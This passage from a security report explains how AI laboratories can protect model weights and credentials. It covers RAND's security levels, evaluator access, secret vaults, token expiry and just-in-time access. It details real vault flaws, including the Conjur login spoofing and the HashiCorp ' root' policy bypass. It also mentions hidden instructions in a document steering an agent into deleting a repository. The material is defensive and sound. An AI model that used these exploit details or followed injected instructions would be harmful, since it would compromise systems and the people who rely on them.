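The study's worked example is an AWS organisation with 250 users, 45 roles and 400 storage buckets and machines. Alice, a developer, should be able to reach only development storage, but her role gives her a route to a more powerful one that can read the production database. The analysis found 12 users with routes like this and 8 roles with excessive permissions. It took 0.3 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for an ordinary graph and 4.2 seconds for a model based on attributes, which are labels attached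 to users and resources.

The main test used artificial policies that imitated those of AWS, with 200 to 4,000 users. With 4,000 users, the hypergraph method took 0.12 seconds, ten times faster than the attribute model. About 6% of its warnings were false, compared with 18% for the attribute model. Sitharaman and colleagues do not report how many real routes each method missed. Missed routes are more serious here than false warnings, which only take up some of an analyst's time, because a missed route can lead to the theft of the weights.

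Despite the title, the test covered only AWS-style policies, and the study leaves analysis across several clouds to future work. The reported graph sizes also match the theoretical formulas almost exactly, and a real company's permissions, with years of exceptions, are unlikely to be so regular. The method is fast on tidy data but still needs a trial on a real organisation's accounts. It would also help with only part of the cycle, because it shows what each account can reach, but people still have to compare this with the logs and decide what the account needs.

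### RAND's five security levels

The permission gap compares a role's permissions with its own past use, so a laboratory cannot use it to decide how many people should have access to its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) proposes numbers, drawing on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. The report defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop, and each level includes the measures of those below it.

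| Level and attackers | People with access | Copies of the weights | Interfaces to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: amateurs | Relevant groups of employees | Encrypted, mainly in cloud data centres | Access control and a log |
| 2: professional opportunists | Relevant employees, including the whole development team | On servers only, with searches for stray copies or a block on making them | Internal network, hardware keys, a record of every interaction |
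| 3: criminal syndicates and insiders | At most 100, 50 or 20, depending on the type of access | In a few centrally managed places, on dedicated machines | Only interfaces that make copying difficult |
| 4: standard operations by leading state hackers | As level 3, with no third parties | In physically separate setups, with output limits built into the hardware | Specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary code |
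| 5: the most capable states' top-priority operations | As level 4, and nobody works alone | On a completely isolated network or in specialised security modules | Outside connections only for critical production use |

Level 2 also requires the security team to track who has access to what and frequently remove unneeded permissions. This is the cycle described above, and it comes before any limit on numbers.

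Level 3 sets a separate limit for each of three kinds of access. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a channel that restricts output, up to 50 may work on the weights directly in an isolated network, and up to 20 may copy them. In the invented laboratory, all 40 engineers could have the first two kinds of access within these limits. A small laboratory therefore has to set lower limits for itself, and it should count everyone with an indirect route to the weights as well as those on the official list.

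The experts disagreed about these numbers more than about most of the measures. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access is cut to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND argues that better interfaces would ease the conflict, because researchers who can do their work without reading the weights do not need permission to read them. It describes three approaches.

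Certified functions are a small set of operations that the security team approves. For ordinary use, researchers send the model text and receive text back. For fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, they exchange inputs, outputs and error signals with the model but never see its weights. Certification is difficult because an operation that returns a single weight looks harmless, but a researcher could repeat it until she had them all.

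**Limited output.** Researchers run any code they like on a server that restricts how much data leaves it. RAND suggests keeping total output below 1% of the weights' size per year. Its example limit is 400 kilobytes an hour, which comes to 3.5 gigabytes a year, or 0.35% of a 1-terabyte model.

In an **isolated room**, researchers work freely on machines without network connections or usable ports, and nobody may carry electronic devices in or out. This is the most flexible approach, but it is expensive and hard to extend to many people.

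One of RAND's examples of limited output is too generous, and the 1% limit on total output is safer. RAND suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, with a maximum of, say, 50 accounts. Together, those accounts could remove 50 gigabytes a month, or a 1-terabyte model in 20 months. RAND also advises assuming that the useful part of the weights is at most a tenth the size of the full file, since a thief can store each number less precisely and may not need the whole model. An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could then take the useful part in two months or less.

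Hardened interfaces also make research harder. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and for interpretability (the study of how models work internally) needs full access to the weights, so its current use is incompatible with all three approaches. The difficulties increase at the top two levels, where the experts disagreed most. RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet achievable.

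### After 2024

RAND offered its levels as a guide, with no certification process, so a laboratory's claim to have reached a given level is hard to check. The EU's 2025 Code has similar rules on hardening interfaces and limiting access, but it leaves out RAND's numbers.

RAND has since extended the framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five levels for weights and adds five for insights. On adoption, it says only that most leading developers might already follow the lower-level practices.

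The new report also shows that the earlier approach stops working for insights. A laboratory can keep its weights in a few places and count the people who have access, but insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. They are also small, so at 400 kilobytes an hour, a one-page description of a new training method would get out in less than half a minute. An engineer could also reveal it in conversation, and the experts rated human routes like this as highly feasible for every class of attacker.

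Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, so a stolen insight could save a competitor a great deal of money and time.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, which means dividing information, staff and systems so that few people know a whole method. A laboratory has to decide who needs an insight before sharing it, because an engineer who loses access to a document still remembers what she read, whereas one who loses access to a weight store can no longer copy the weights. Compartmentalisation slows research, because people often make progress by combining ideas from different teams. According to the report, security is likely to conflict more with productivity for insights than for weights at the top two levels, where the measures include restrictions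 on researchers' travel and communication.

### Access for outside evaluators

Minimisation also conflicts with independent testing. Evaluators from outside a company check whether its models have dangerous abilities and whether their safeguards hold, and some of this work needs access to the model's internals. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, examine the problem for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They distinguish three levels of access:

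- Black-box access lets evaluators send prompts and read the answers.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible words, and may include fine-tuning.
- White-box access includes the weights, the training data and detailed development documents.

Black-box tests cover a limited number of inputs, and evaluators may misjudge why the model gave a particular answer. The EU's Code therefore commits companies to give independent evaluators "sufficient access", including to internal components where appropriate, but nobody has agreed on what is sufficient. RAND's level 4, by contrast, never allows third parties access to the weights.

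Giving outsiders access is risky even when they are honest. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

Hurel and colleagues propose a matrix that rates each type of access against each type of risk. A rating is high if the attack would be much harder without that access, medium if the access clearly helps, and low if it contributes only indirectly. These are some of the ratings:

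| Type of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Not applicable | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | Not applicable |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | High | High |

The matrix helps a company give evaluators only the access a test requires. For example, a team that studies a model's internal activity may need to read the model's internals but does not need to change them. The report calls its ratings indicative and bases them on published research, reported incidents and the views of 39 experts. At least one rating, "not applicable", appears to understate the risk, because an evaluator who can still read a model's internals after a contract ends could copy later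 versions. Google, which develops such models, supported the project.

RAND's interfaces could partly resolve the conflict. Evaluators could run their own code on the weights inside the company's environment and take away only a limited quantity of results, which would provide much of the benefit of white-box access without a copy of the model. Hurel and colleagues recommend similar environments that block exports, along with fixed-term contracts and credentials that expire automatically. This arrangement would still break RAND's level 4 rule. It would also let the company see which tests are run, which may matter to evaluators who want to test it without warning.

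## Storing and issuing credentials from a vault

Removing a researcher's role on the weight store does little good if she can find the store's key in an old chat message, because the store accepts anyone with a valid key. The researcher with the pipeline file reached the weights similarly, by printing a key left in the cluster. A vault is a service that keeps credentials encrypted, releases or creates them under a policy, and logs each use. In 2024, OpenAI used key management services for this purpose in its research infrastructure, and only authorised people and programs could retrieve or change the secrets in them.

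### Keys in code, chat and laptops

Without a vault, people copy keys to wherever they need them. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), a report by GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, counted 28.65 million new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Leaked secrets for AI services rose 81% to 1,275,105, including about 113,000 keys to the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Leaks of keys to Weights & Biases, an experiment tracker, more than doubled. In early 2026, GitGuardian also found secrets leaking from public workspaces for OpenClaw, an AI assistant. They included Kubernetes credentials with full control of a financial start-up's cluster.

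Many leaked keys no longer work, so the raw counts overstate the danger. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, and confirmed that 2,117 (8.8%) worked at the time. *Keys on Doormats* (2026), which counted only valid keys to 14 popular services, found 1,748 across 10 million popular websites. About half of the exposed keys disappeared within two weeks after the researchers reported their findings.

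GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal code repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. It also found that 28% of incidents came entirely from outside code repositories, in tools such as Slack and Jira, where people paste keys while fixing urgent problems. The malicious software packages in the Shai-Hulud 2 attack collected secrets from 6,943 machines, 59% of which were build servers rather than individual users' computers. At least 3,760 of those secrets still worked, and each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine.

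Deleting a leaked key from a file does not make it safe, because other copies may survive. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) recovered AI-service keys from three language models that had memorised them, but did not test whether the keys still worked. The owner has to revoke the key at the service that issued it, and many do not. Nearly 70% of the leaked secrets that GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2025, and over 64% still worked a year later. At that rate, the number still working would take almost eight years to halve.

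### Layers of encryption

Suppose the invented laboratory moves its checkpoint storage key into HashiCorp Vault, one of the most widely used programs of this kind. Before writing the storage key to disk, Vault encrypts it with a data key. Vault stores the data key on the same disk, encrypted under a root key, which other systems often call a master key. It stores the root key there too, encrypted under what HashiCorp's *Seal/Unseal* calls the unseal key. Only the unseal key is kept elsewhere, so a thief who copies the disk or a backup of it gets nothing readable.

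Layering the keys makes them easy to change. If somebody who knew the unseal key leaves, the laboratory can encrypt the root key under a new one without re-encrypting the thousands of secrets below it. The old unseal key will still open backups made before the change.

Vault starts in a sealed state, in which it can find its data but cannot decrypt it. Once somebody supplies the unseal key, the root key stays in the server's memory until an operator seals the vault, the server restarts or the storage fails. The encryption therefore protects the data on a stopped server and in backups, but not from an attacker who controls the server while it is running.

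The laboratory could entrust the unseal key to a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a key without revealing it, or to a cloud company's key management service. At start-up, Vault sends the encrypted root key to the device or service and gets it back decrypted. This is convenient when a server restarts overnight, because nobody has to unseal the vault by hand. It also adds an arrow to the laboratory's graph of indirect privilege, because a cloud administrator who can both use the unseal key and copy the vault's disk can open the vault.

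Losing the device or service can mean losing every secret. HashiCorp Vault issues recovery keys to people who use this method, but the keys only authorise sensitive operations. HashiCorp warns that they cannot decrypt the root key, so they will not open the vault if the outside service has failed. The paid edition can use two or three such services at once, for example in different cloud regions.

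### Shamir's secret sharing

By default, Vault divides the unseal key among several people. Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published a method for doing this in 1979. It avoids two problems with cutting the key into pieces, which are that anyone holding a piece would have less of the key left to guess and that losing one piece would lose the whole key. In its simplest form, Shamir's method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point does not.

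Take a secret of 7 and three key-holders, any two of whom should be able to recover it. The software picks a random number, in this case 3, and forms the line

f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 17)

where "mod 17" means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The secret is the value at x = 0. The software gives each person the value at a different point and then erases the line:

- f(1) = 7 + 3 = 10
- f(2) = 7 + 6 = 13
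- f(3) = 7 + 9 = 16

Any two people can redraw the line and recover the secret, 7. The shares 10 and 13 are one step apart, so the slope is 3, and one step back from 10 gives 7. The shares 10 and 16 differ by 6 over two steps, so the slope is again 3, and one step back from 10 gives 7. The shares 13 and 16 also give a slope of 3, and two steps back from 13 gives 7.

One person alone learns nothing about the secret. Someone with the share 10 knows only that the secret plus the slope leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 17. A secret of 7 fits if the slope is 3, a secret of 0 fits if it is 10, and a secret of 12 fits if it is 15, because 12 + 15 = 27 and 27 − 17 = 10. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the software chose the slope at random. The remainders are essential because with ordinary whole numbers and a positive slope, a share of 10 at the first point would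 reveal that the secret was below 10.

To require three people instead of two, the software uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, a threshold of k people needs a polynomial of degree k − 1. Real keys are far larger than 7, so programs use a much larger modulus or split each byte into shares separately.

The threshold has to guard against both absence and theft. Suppose each person independently has a 5% chance of being unreachable when the vault needs opening. With a two-of-three scheme, the chance that at least two are missing is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. With three-of-five, the chance that at least three are missing is about 0.1%. If a thief has a 5% chance of obtaining each share, the same figures give the chance of obtaining enough shares to open the vault. These figures don't hold if several people keep their shares in the same password manager,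 because one theft would take them all.

People can enter their shares from different computers, so no one's computer needs more than one share. But an attacker who already controls the server can read the full key when the server reassembles it. Each server in a group needs the full threshold of shares, so three servers with a threshold of three need nine entries after a power cut. HashiCorp considers automatic unsealing the better experience for most users. Sealing takes only one operator with root privileges. This lets the laboratory lock its secrets quickly during an intrusion, but also lets one hostile administrator stop every job that depends on them.

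### Request, release and rotation

Once the vault is open, a training job can request the storage key:

1. The job logs in. According to Cyata, a company that secures the identities of AI agents, HashiCorp Vault supports 14 login methods by default, including passwords and certificates.
2. The vault looks up the policies attached to that identity and checks whether any of them allows the job to read this particular secret.
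3. It decrypts the key and sends it to the job over an encrypted connection.
4. It records the request and the response.

The log would become a second store of secrets if it contained them in full. HashiCorp's security bulletin *HCSEC-2025-14* (2025) explains that Vault replaces some fields with a fingerprint that it computes using a secret key. An investigator who finds the storage key on a public website can have Vault compute the same fingerprint, then search the log for everyone who received the key. What they did with it will appear only in the storage service's own log, if that service records reads.

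Rotation means replacing a credential with a new one and revoking the old one. Many services allow two valid keys at a time, so the laboratory can create a second storage key, put it in the vault, wait for the programs to fetch it, check that no requests still use the first key, and then revoke it. Re-encrypting the vault's contents under new keys is a different operation and would not stop a thief who already has the storage key.

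The hard part of replacing a key is finding everything that uses the old one. GitGuardian says teams often leave a leaked key in place for fear of breaking something, because credentials are built into software images, copied into several repositories and shared with suppliers. A vault makes rotation easier for programs that fetch the key each time they need it, but a program that saved a copy to a file will still fail when the old key is revoked.

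### Check-out, injection and dynamic secrets

The steps above end with the requester holding the key, but a vault can also grant access in other ways. With check-out, a person requests a password, reads it and uses it, and the vault then changes it. With injection, the user's session passes through the vault or a connected gateway, which adds the credential, so the user never sees it. With a dynamic secret, the vault creates a new credential for one requester and deletes it when its lease (the period it was issued for) ends.

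| Delivery | What a thief on the user's machine gains | What a thief in the vault gains |
|---|---|---|
| Check-out | The password, usable from anywhere the service allows until the vault changes it | Every stored password |
| Injection | Whatever the session allows, for as long as the thief can use it | Every stored password, and control of the sessions |
| Dynamic secret | A credential limited to one task, usable until its lease ends | The credential that creates the others |

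For the checkpoint store, check-out is the weakest choice. A thief who copies the key from an engineer's laptop can download every checkpoint from another machine, and the store's log will show only an account that several people share. Injection avoids this and lets the laboratory apply output limits at the gateway. But if a training job writes a 1-terabyte checkpoint every hour, the gateway has to carry about 280 megabytes a second without interruption, and the run may stall if the gateway fails.

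A dynamic secret lets the job connect to the store directly. The vault has the cloud service create a credential for one folder, valid for perhaps an hour. An hour is long enough to steal the whole model at 280 megabytes a second, so the credential's scope matters at least as much as its lifetime. A job that only saves checkpoints can be allowed to write new files but not to read existing ones, and a restart can use a separate credential.

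The inference provider's API key is different because the vault could create a fresh key for each user only if it held a credential that can manage keys, such as an OpenAI admin key. That credential would be much more dangerous than the ordinary key the vault was protecting. Injection is usually a better fit, because requests to a model are small compared with checkpoints. An attacker on a developer's laptop could still send requests at the laboratory's expense, but only through a gateway that can limit and block them. AI gateways such as LiteLLM work this way.

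Injection also suits AI agents, because any key an agent receives can end up in its instructions, conversation history or error messages. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a vault that attaches a key only to requests bound for one website. They searched for the key from inside the agent's environment, checking program settings, outgoing requests and 12 common file locations. They also sent requests to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and to two unrelated services. The key appeared in none of these places, while a request to GitHub that needed it succeeded. All 16 security tests had the expected result, but a second connection failed because the vault put the key in the wrong part of the request.

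The researchers work for Corvic AI, which makes the vault, and they did not test what happens when a website redirects a request or attackers control the destination. Their own risk ratings also show the limits of hiding a key. On a scale up to 25, they lowered the risk of a key leaking to other websites from 20 to 4, but the risk from a key with excessive permissions only from 20 to 15. If a GitHub key allows deletion, hidden instructions in a document can still mislead an agent into deleting a repository, even though the agent never sees the key.

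### The first credential

All these methods start with a login to the vault. An engineer can log in with her hardware key, but a training job that starts overnight needs its own credential before it can request others. If that first credential is in a file beside the program, anyone who copies the file can log in as the job and retrieve whatever the job is allowed to read. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) cites a ratio of more than 80 machine identities to each human one. At 80 to 1, the laboratory's 40 engineers would imply 3,200 machine identities, each of which might need a first credential.

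A saved first credential still has some advantages over a saved storage key. The vault can accept it only from certain network addresses, limit it to a few secrets and revoke it in one place. A stronger approach is for the scheduler to deliver a single-use token as the job starts. If a thief uses the token first, the job's login fails, which reveals the theft.

The scheduler then needs permission to issue such tokens, so it has the same problem. So does the vault at start-up, since its unseal key is in effect its own first credential. The chain has to end with something that does not depend on another stored secret, such as a person with a share of the key or a hardware module. For programs, it commonly ends with an identity issued by the cloud or cluster that runs them. The vault must then check that identity correctly, and in 2025 researchers found that one widely used vault did not.

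### Flaws inside two vaults

That vault was Conjur, from the security company CyberArk. A program running in AWS could log in to it without a stored credential by signing a request with its AWS identity. Conjur forwarded the request to an AWS service, which checked the signature and returned the program's name. The service has a separate address in each AWS region, and Conjur worked out which address to use from text in the request. Researchers at Cyata found that a false region name could make Conjur send the request to a server they controlled, which replied that the caller was genuine.

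Further errors let the researchers turn this false login into full control. Conjur did not check whether the identity logging in belonged to a machine, so they logged in as a policy, an internal record that owned a group of machines. They used it to register a new machine under a name they chose, attached a template containing their own code, and got Conjur to run the code. They needed no password, token or AWS account, and assumed only that the customer had set up the AWS login as CyberArk's documentation described. CyberArk announced fixes for the five flaws on 15 July 2025 in *Addressing recent vulnerabilities and our commitment to security*, and reported no known attacks.

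Cyata found nine more flaws in HashiCorp Vault, but none let an outsider in by default. Several weakened the login. For example, when Vault checked passwords against a company directory, it counted failed attempts separately for each exact spelling of a user name, although most directories ignore capitals and surrounding spaces. By varying these, an attacker could make about 10 billion guesses at one account before running out of attempts. Another flaw, over eight years old, let someone with the private key of one trusted machine log in under the name of another.

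Attacks using the most serious flaws started from an account that already had administrative power. Vault forbids administrators to assign themselves its unrestricted "root" policy, but its check rejected only that exact word. A later step ignored capitals and spaces, so an administrator could gain the policy by entering " root" with a space in front. With root power, they could then turn an audit log into a program that Vault would load, because Vault let them choose where to write the log, what each line began with and whether the computer could run the file. The audit log flaw had existed for nine years.

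Cyata's *Vault Fault* lists the flaw, CVE-2025-6000, with a severity of 9.1 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-6000* rates it "Important rather than Critical" because the attacker must already be a privileged user. According to HashiCorp's bulletin, the attack also requires the customer to have configured a directory for plugins, and the company's hosted version was not vulnerable. HashiCorp released fixes before Cyata published its findings. As of 1 August 2025, the flaw's entry in the public register, MITRE's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via Plugin Catalog Abuse* (2025), recorded no exploitation.

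Red Hat's reasoning is sound for ranking flaws in general, but it should reassure a laboratory less, because vault administrators' accounts are among the first that a capable attacker would try to steal. An intruder who can run code on the server can also destroy the vault. Cyata found that deleting a single file would make all stored data permanently unreadable, so the laboratory needs an offline backup that the vault's administrators cannot alter.

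Cyata sells identity controls and benefits from alarm about vaults, but both suppliers confirmed and fixed the flaws. Most of the flaws arose because two parts of a program interpreted a name differently, or because the program trusted information supplied by the caller, and secret sharing does not protect against such mistakes. None of the flaws involved breaking the encryption.

### Attacks through suppliers

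A laboratory may also depend on keys outside its own vault. BeyondTrust sells tools for managing privileged access, including a cloud service that lets support staff operate a customer's computers. On 8 December 2024, it told the US Treasury that an attacker had obtained a key that secured this service. The Treasury told the Senate that the attacker used the key to override the service's security, reach staff workstations and open unclassified documents (US Treasury, 2024). It attributed the attack to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

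BeyondTrust's investigation, quoted in The Hacker News' *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (2025), traced the attack to a previously unknown flaw in another company's application. The attacker used the flaw to access a system in one of BeyondTrust's AWS accounts, and from there obtained an infrastructure API key that worked on a separate AWS account. The attacker then used the key to reset local passwords in the support service. The incident involved 17 customers. According to a Western Australian government notice, WA SOC's *BeyondTrust Discloses Data Breach Details* (2025), no other BeyondTrust products were affected.

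In the laboratory's graph of indirect privilege, the supplier's key would be a point with an arrow to every computer the service could operate. The laboratory could not rotate that key or see who was using it. It could only choose which machines the service could reach, and exclude those with access to the weights.

Attackers have also targeted other suppliers of privileged access. Microsoft (2025) reported that since late 2024 a Chinese espionage group, Silk Typhoon, had been using stolen API keys and credentials associated with companies in privileged-access management, cloud applications and cloud data management. The group used the keys to enter the systems of those companies' customers, mostly in state and local government and the IT sector. Once inside, it reset default administrator accounts, created new users and cleared the logs of its actions. In other intrusions, it moved from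 office networks into the cloud and stole passwords from cloud key vaults.

SecurityWeek's *China Hackers Behind US Treasury Breach Caught Targeting IT Supply Chain* and the security company Rapid7 both link Silk Typhoon to the Treasury breach, but neither the Treasury's letter nor Microsoft's report does. Rapid7 also gives a different account of the method, attributing the breach to two flaws in BeyondTrust's own software. Its *CVE-2026-1731* describes a later BeyondTrust flaw that attackers could exploit without logging in. Researchers found the flaw with the help of AI and estimated that about 8,500 installations on the internet might be vulnerable. BeyondTrust had not reported any attacks using it when Rapid7 published.

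AI platforms also store many of their customers' keys. Kenney and colleagues recount that in June 2024 Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to the secrets in Spaces, its service for hosting AI applications, and advised affected users to replace their credentials. Its disclosure did not establish that the intruder had taken every secret. GitGuardian's researchers later found a flaw in Smithery.ai, which hosts more than 3,000 MCP servers. One token with excessive permissions would have let an attacker run code on all of them and collect the keys of thousands of customers.

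### One vault or many copies

These cases support the objection that a vault gathers everything worth stealing in one place. As an invented example, suppose the laboratory keeps each of its 500 secrets in eight places, and each copy has an independent 1% chance of leaking in a year. The chance that a given secret leaks is 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%, so the laboratory should expect to lose about 39 secrets a year. If it moves them all into a vault that has a 1% chance of a complete breach each year, the expected loss falls to 5 a year. But the laboratory would then lose all 500 secrets at once in about one year in 100, and none in the other years.

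An organisation with many secrets of similar value might reasonably fear a single vault breach more than a steady trickle of leaks, because it would have to replace every secret within days, possibly while its systems were failing. For an AI laboratory, a few credentials matter far more than the rest, and losing the key to the weights would be a disaster whether or not the other 499 were lost too. The vault cuts the yearly chance of losing that key from 7.7% to 1%. On these figures, scattered copies would be safer for the weights only if the vault's own chance of a breach were above 7.7% a year. The flaws and intrusions of 2024 and 2025 show that such breaches can happen, but not how often.

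The benefit also depends on people not keeping copies of keys outside the vault. If engineers leave two copies of the weight key elsewhere, its chance of leaking rises from 1% to about 3%. GitGuardian found that only 4% of the incidents it analysed involved secrets in both code and collaboration tools. It suspects that many companies use a vault to keep keys out of their code but then share the same keys in chat. Injection and dynamic secrets reduce the temptation to do this, because the user either has no key to paste or has one that soon stops working.

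A laboratory can limit the risk of concentrating credentials in one vault by keeping those for its model weights in a second vault, with different administrators, a separate network and its own unseal key. An intruder who takes over the general vault would still have to break into the second. If both run the same software, one flaw may expose both, so the second should accept connections from as few machines as possible. The second vault also needs its own servers, key-holders and backups, which is a reason to reserve it for the few credentials that allow someone to copy or replace a model.

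## Credentials that expire and access granted on request

An engineer whose account always has cluster-admin permission can get a new credential from the vault at any time, even if each one expires within an hour. An attacker who controls her account can do the same. Just-in-time access removes the permission itself between tasks. The engineer requests it for a particular job and loses it automatically after a set time.

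OpenAI's AccessManager already worked this way for sensitive resources in 2024. OpenAI's *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, a job advertisement, describes plans to scale the service for AI agents as well as staff, and to replace broad standing privilege with access that depends on risk. These plans may differ from what OpenAI runs today.

### A two-hour grant

Suppose one of the invented laboratory's engineers has to restore a damaged checkpoint, which takes more access than her everyday role gives her. A real service of this kind is Privileged Identity Management (PIM), part of Microsoft's staff directory, Entra ID. With a similar service, her afternoon would go like this:

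1. **Eligibility.** An administrator has already marked her account as eligible for the restore role. This gives her no power over the weight store, only the right to ask for it, and the eligibility can have its own end date.
2. **Request.** At 14:00 she selects the role, types a reason and asks for two hours. She can also narrow the request to particular resources, add a ticket number or choose a later start.
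3. **Policy check.** The service compares her request with the rules for that role. Microsoft's *Configure Privileged Identity Management* allows a maximum duration of between 1 and 24 hours. Some roles also need another person's approval.
4. **Fresh login.** She touches her hardware key again, to show that the request does not come from someone using the session she opened that morning.
5. **Issue.** The service adds the role to her account, and the login server issues a signed token that includes it.
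6. **Use.** Her tools attach the token to each command, and the store checks it each time.
7. **Expiry.** At 16:00 the service removes the role.

Microsoft says its Privileged Identity Management (PIM) service adds and removes roles within seconds. Applications may take longer to apply the change because some cache users' roles. An engineer may therefore have to sign out and back in before a new role works, and may still have access to an application after her role has been removed.

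The grant and the token also have separate expiry times. If the login server issues one-hour tokens, she will need at least two that afternoon. A token issued at 15:50 would normally last until 16:50, 50 minutes after the grant ends. To prevent this, the login server can shorten the last token so that it expires with the grant.

### How a server checks a token

A common format for such tokens is the JSON Web Token, a short signed record of named fields. Jones's *JSON Web Token (JWT)* (2015) defines most of the fields below but makes them optional. Bertocci's *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* requires all seven in access tokens, which programs present to servers to gain access.

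| Field | Value in the engineer's token | What the store does with it |
|---|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | The laboratory's login server | Rejects the token unless this exactly matches the issuer it trusts |
| sub (subject) | The engineer's account | Identifies the account in its decisions and logs |
| aud (audience) | The weight store | Rejects a token meant for any other server |
| client_id | The restore tool | Identifies the program that asked for the token |
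| iat (issued at) | 14:00 | Can work out the token's age |
| exp (expiry) | 15:00 | Rejects the token from this time on |
| jti (token ID) | A unique string | Can recognise a token that somebody presents twice |

The store also checks that the record is an access token rather than some other signed record, and verifies the signature with the login server's public key. Once it has that key, it can make all these checks without contacting the login server. The signature covers the expiry time, so a thief cannot extend a token's life by editing it.

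The standard requires an expiry time but sets no maximum, so a token that expires can still last for months. Bertocci's own example token has an issue time of 1,618,354,090 and an expiry time of 1,639,528,912, in seconds since the start of 1970, so it lasts about 245 days.

Engineers usually log in to a machine's command line over Secure Shell (SSH), which can use certificates instead of tokens. *SSH Certificate Format* (Miller, 2026), a draft internet standard, gives each certificate a start time, an end time and a list of the account names it is valid for. A certificate can also restrict its holder to one command or to certain network addresses. A server that does not recognise one of these restrictions must refuse the certificate, so old software cannot accept a certificate without enforcing its limits. The format also allows an end value that means "never expires", which a laboratory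 would need to forbid.

Expiry depends on the server's clock. Both token standards allow a few minutes' leeway for differences between clocks. When the difference is larger, servers reject valid users, and Okta's *SSH to ASA Server Fails with Error Certificate Invalid* traces messages such as "expired" and "not yet valid" to servers whose clocks have drifted. An attacker who could set a server's clock back could also make it accept an expired certificate.

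### Expiry and revocation

Suppose the laboratory discovers at 14:20 that someone has copied the engineer's token. The laboratory disables her account, but the token's signature is still valid, and a store that checks only the fields above will accept it until 15:00. Wong (2025) described the same delay in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing code and build pipelines, where access could continue for up to an hour after an administrator disabled an account.

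To stop a token before it expires, the login server has to send a revocation message to every server that might accept it. The message can get lost or arrive late, and some servers may be unable to act on it. Expiry needs no message, because each server already has the end time and a clock. Expiry also works when nobody has noticed that the token was stolen, which revocation cannot do.

Microsoft's revocation system, continuous access evaluation, notifies participating services of events such as a disabled account or a password change. Microsoft aimed for instant enforcement but warned that these notifications could take up to 15 minutes to spread. The user's program must also understand the reply telling it to fetch a new token. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) describes how Fabian Bader timed revocation in 15 scenarios. Some tokens not covered by continuous access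 evaluation also stopped working before they expired, for instance after an account was deleted. Bader ran the series only once, so the results do not show how much the delays vary.

Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* says that tokens under continuous access evaluation last up to 28 hours instead of the usual hour, which makes applications more stable and, in the company's view, does not weaken security. Microsoft had first tried shorter token lifetimes, which made services slower and less reliable without removing the risk, according to lydiagraslie's *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous*. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer lifetimes are not necessarily good. If the message revoking access never arrives, a stolen token can work for more than a day.

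A server can use both methods. Upsun, a cloud hosting company, issues SSH certificates that last 15 minutes and also checks at each connection that the user's session still exists. The check detects changes made after Upsun signed the certificate. If the check misses a change, the certificate still expires within 15 minutes.

### Sessions that outlive their tokens

Miller's draft requires an SSH server to check a certificate's dates each time it decides whether to let somebody in, but a connection that is already open may not need another check. An engineer who connects at 14:59 with a certificate that expires at 15:00 could still be typing commands that evening. Kubernetes checks every new request, but a single request can open a command line inside a running program and keep it open for hours.

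Work started during the grant can also continue after it expires. A background copying job keeps running when its owner loses the role, and any access key she created during the grant still works. To enforce a two-hour limit, the laboratory has to close open connections and stop leftover jobs when the grant ends, and keep permission to create credentials out of most roles.

### Exposure in account-hours

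Privileged account-hours are the number of accounts with a privileged permission multiplied by the hours they hold it. Originally, all 40 engineers held cluster-admin permanently, for a total of 40 × 168 = 6,720 account-hours a week. If they instead make 60 requests a week and get two hours of access for each, the total is 60 × 2 = 120, a 56-fold cut. Even 4 permanent administrators would total 4 × 168 = 672.

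The reduction is smaller during working hours. If all 60 grants fall within a 40-hour working week, an average of three accounts are privileged at any moment in those hours, compared with 40 before, a reduction of about 13-fold.

Engineers can lower the total further by giving up the role when they finish, which PIM allows from five minutes after activation. If each task takes 30 minutes, this would reduce the total to 30 account-hours. However, Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026) reports that many organisations set the maximum above four hours, and that users often leave the duration unchanged. At four hours a grant, the laboratory's total would be 240 account-hours.

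A more serious problem with the 56-fold figure is that all 40 accounts are still eligible for the role, so a thief who controls any one of them can request it. In the laboratory's graph of indirect privilege, every eligible account keeps its arrow to cluster-admin, however few hours the role is active. But the thief now has to make a request, which leaves a record and gives the laboratory a chance to refuse.

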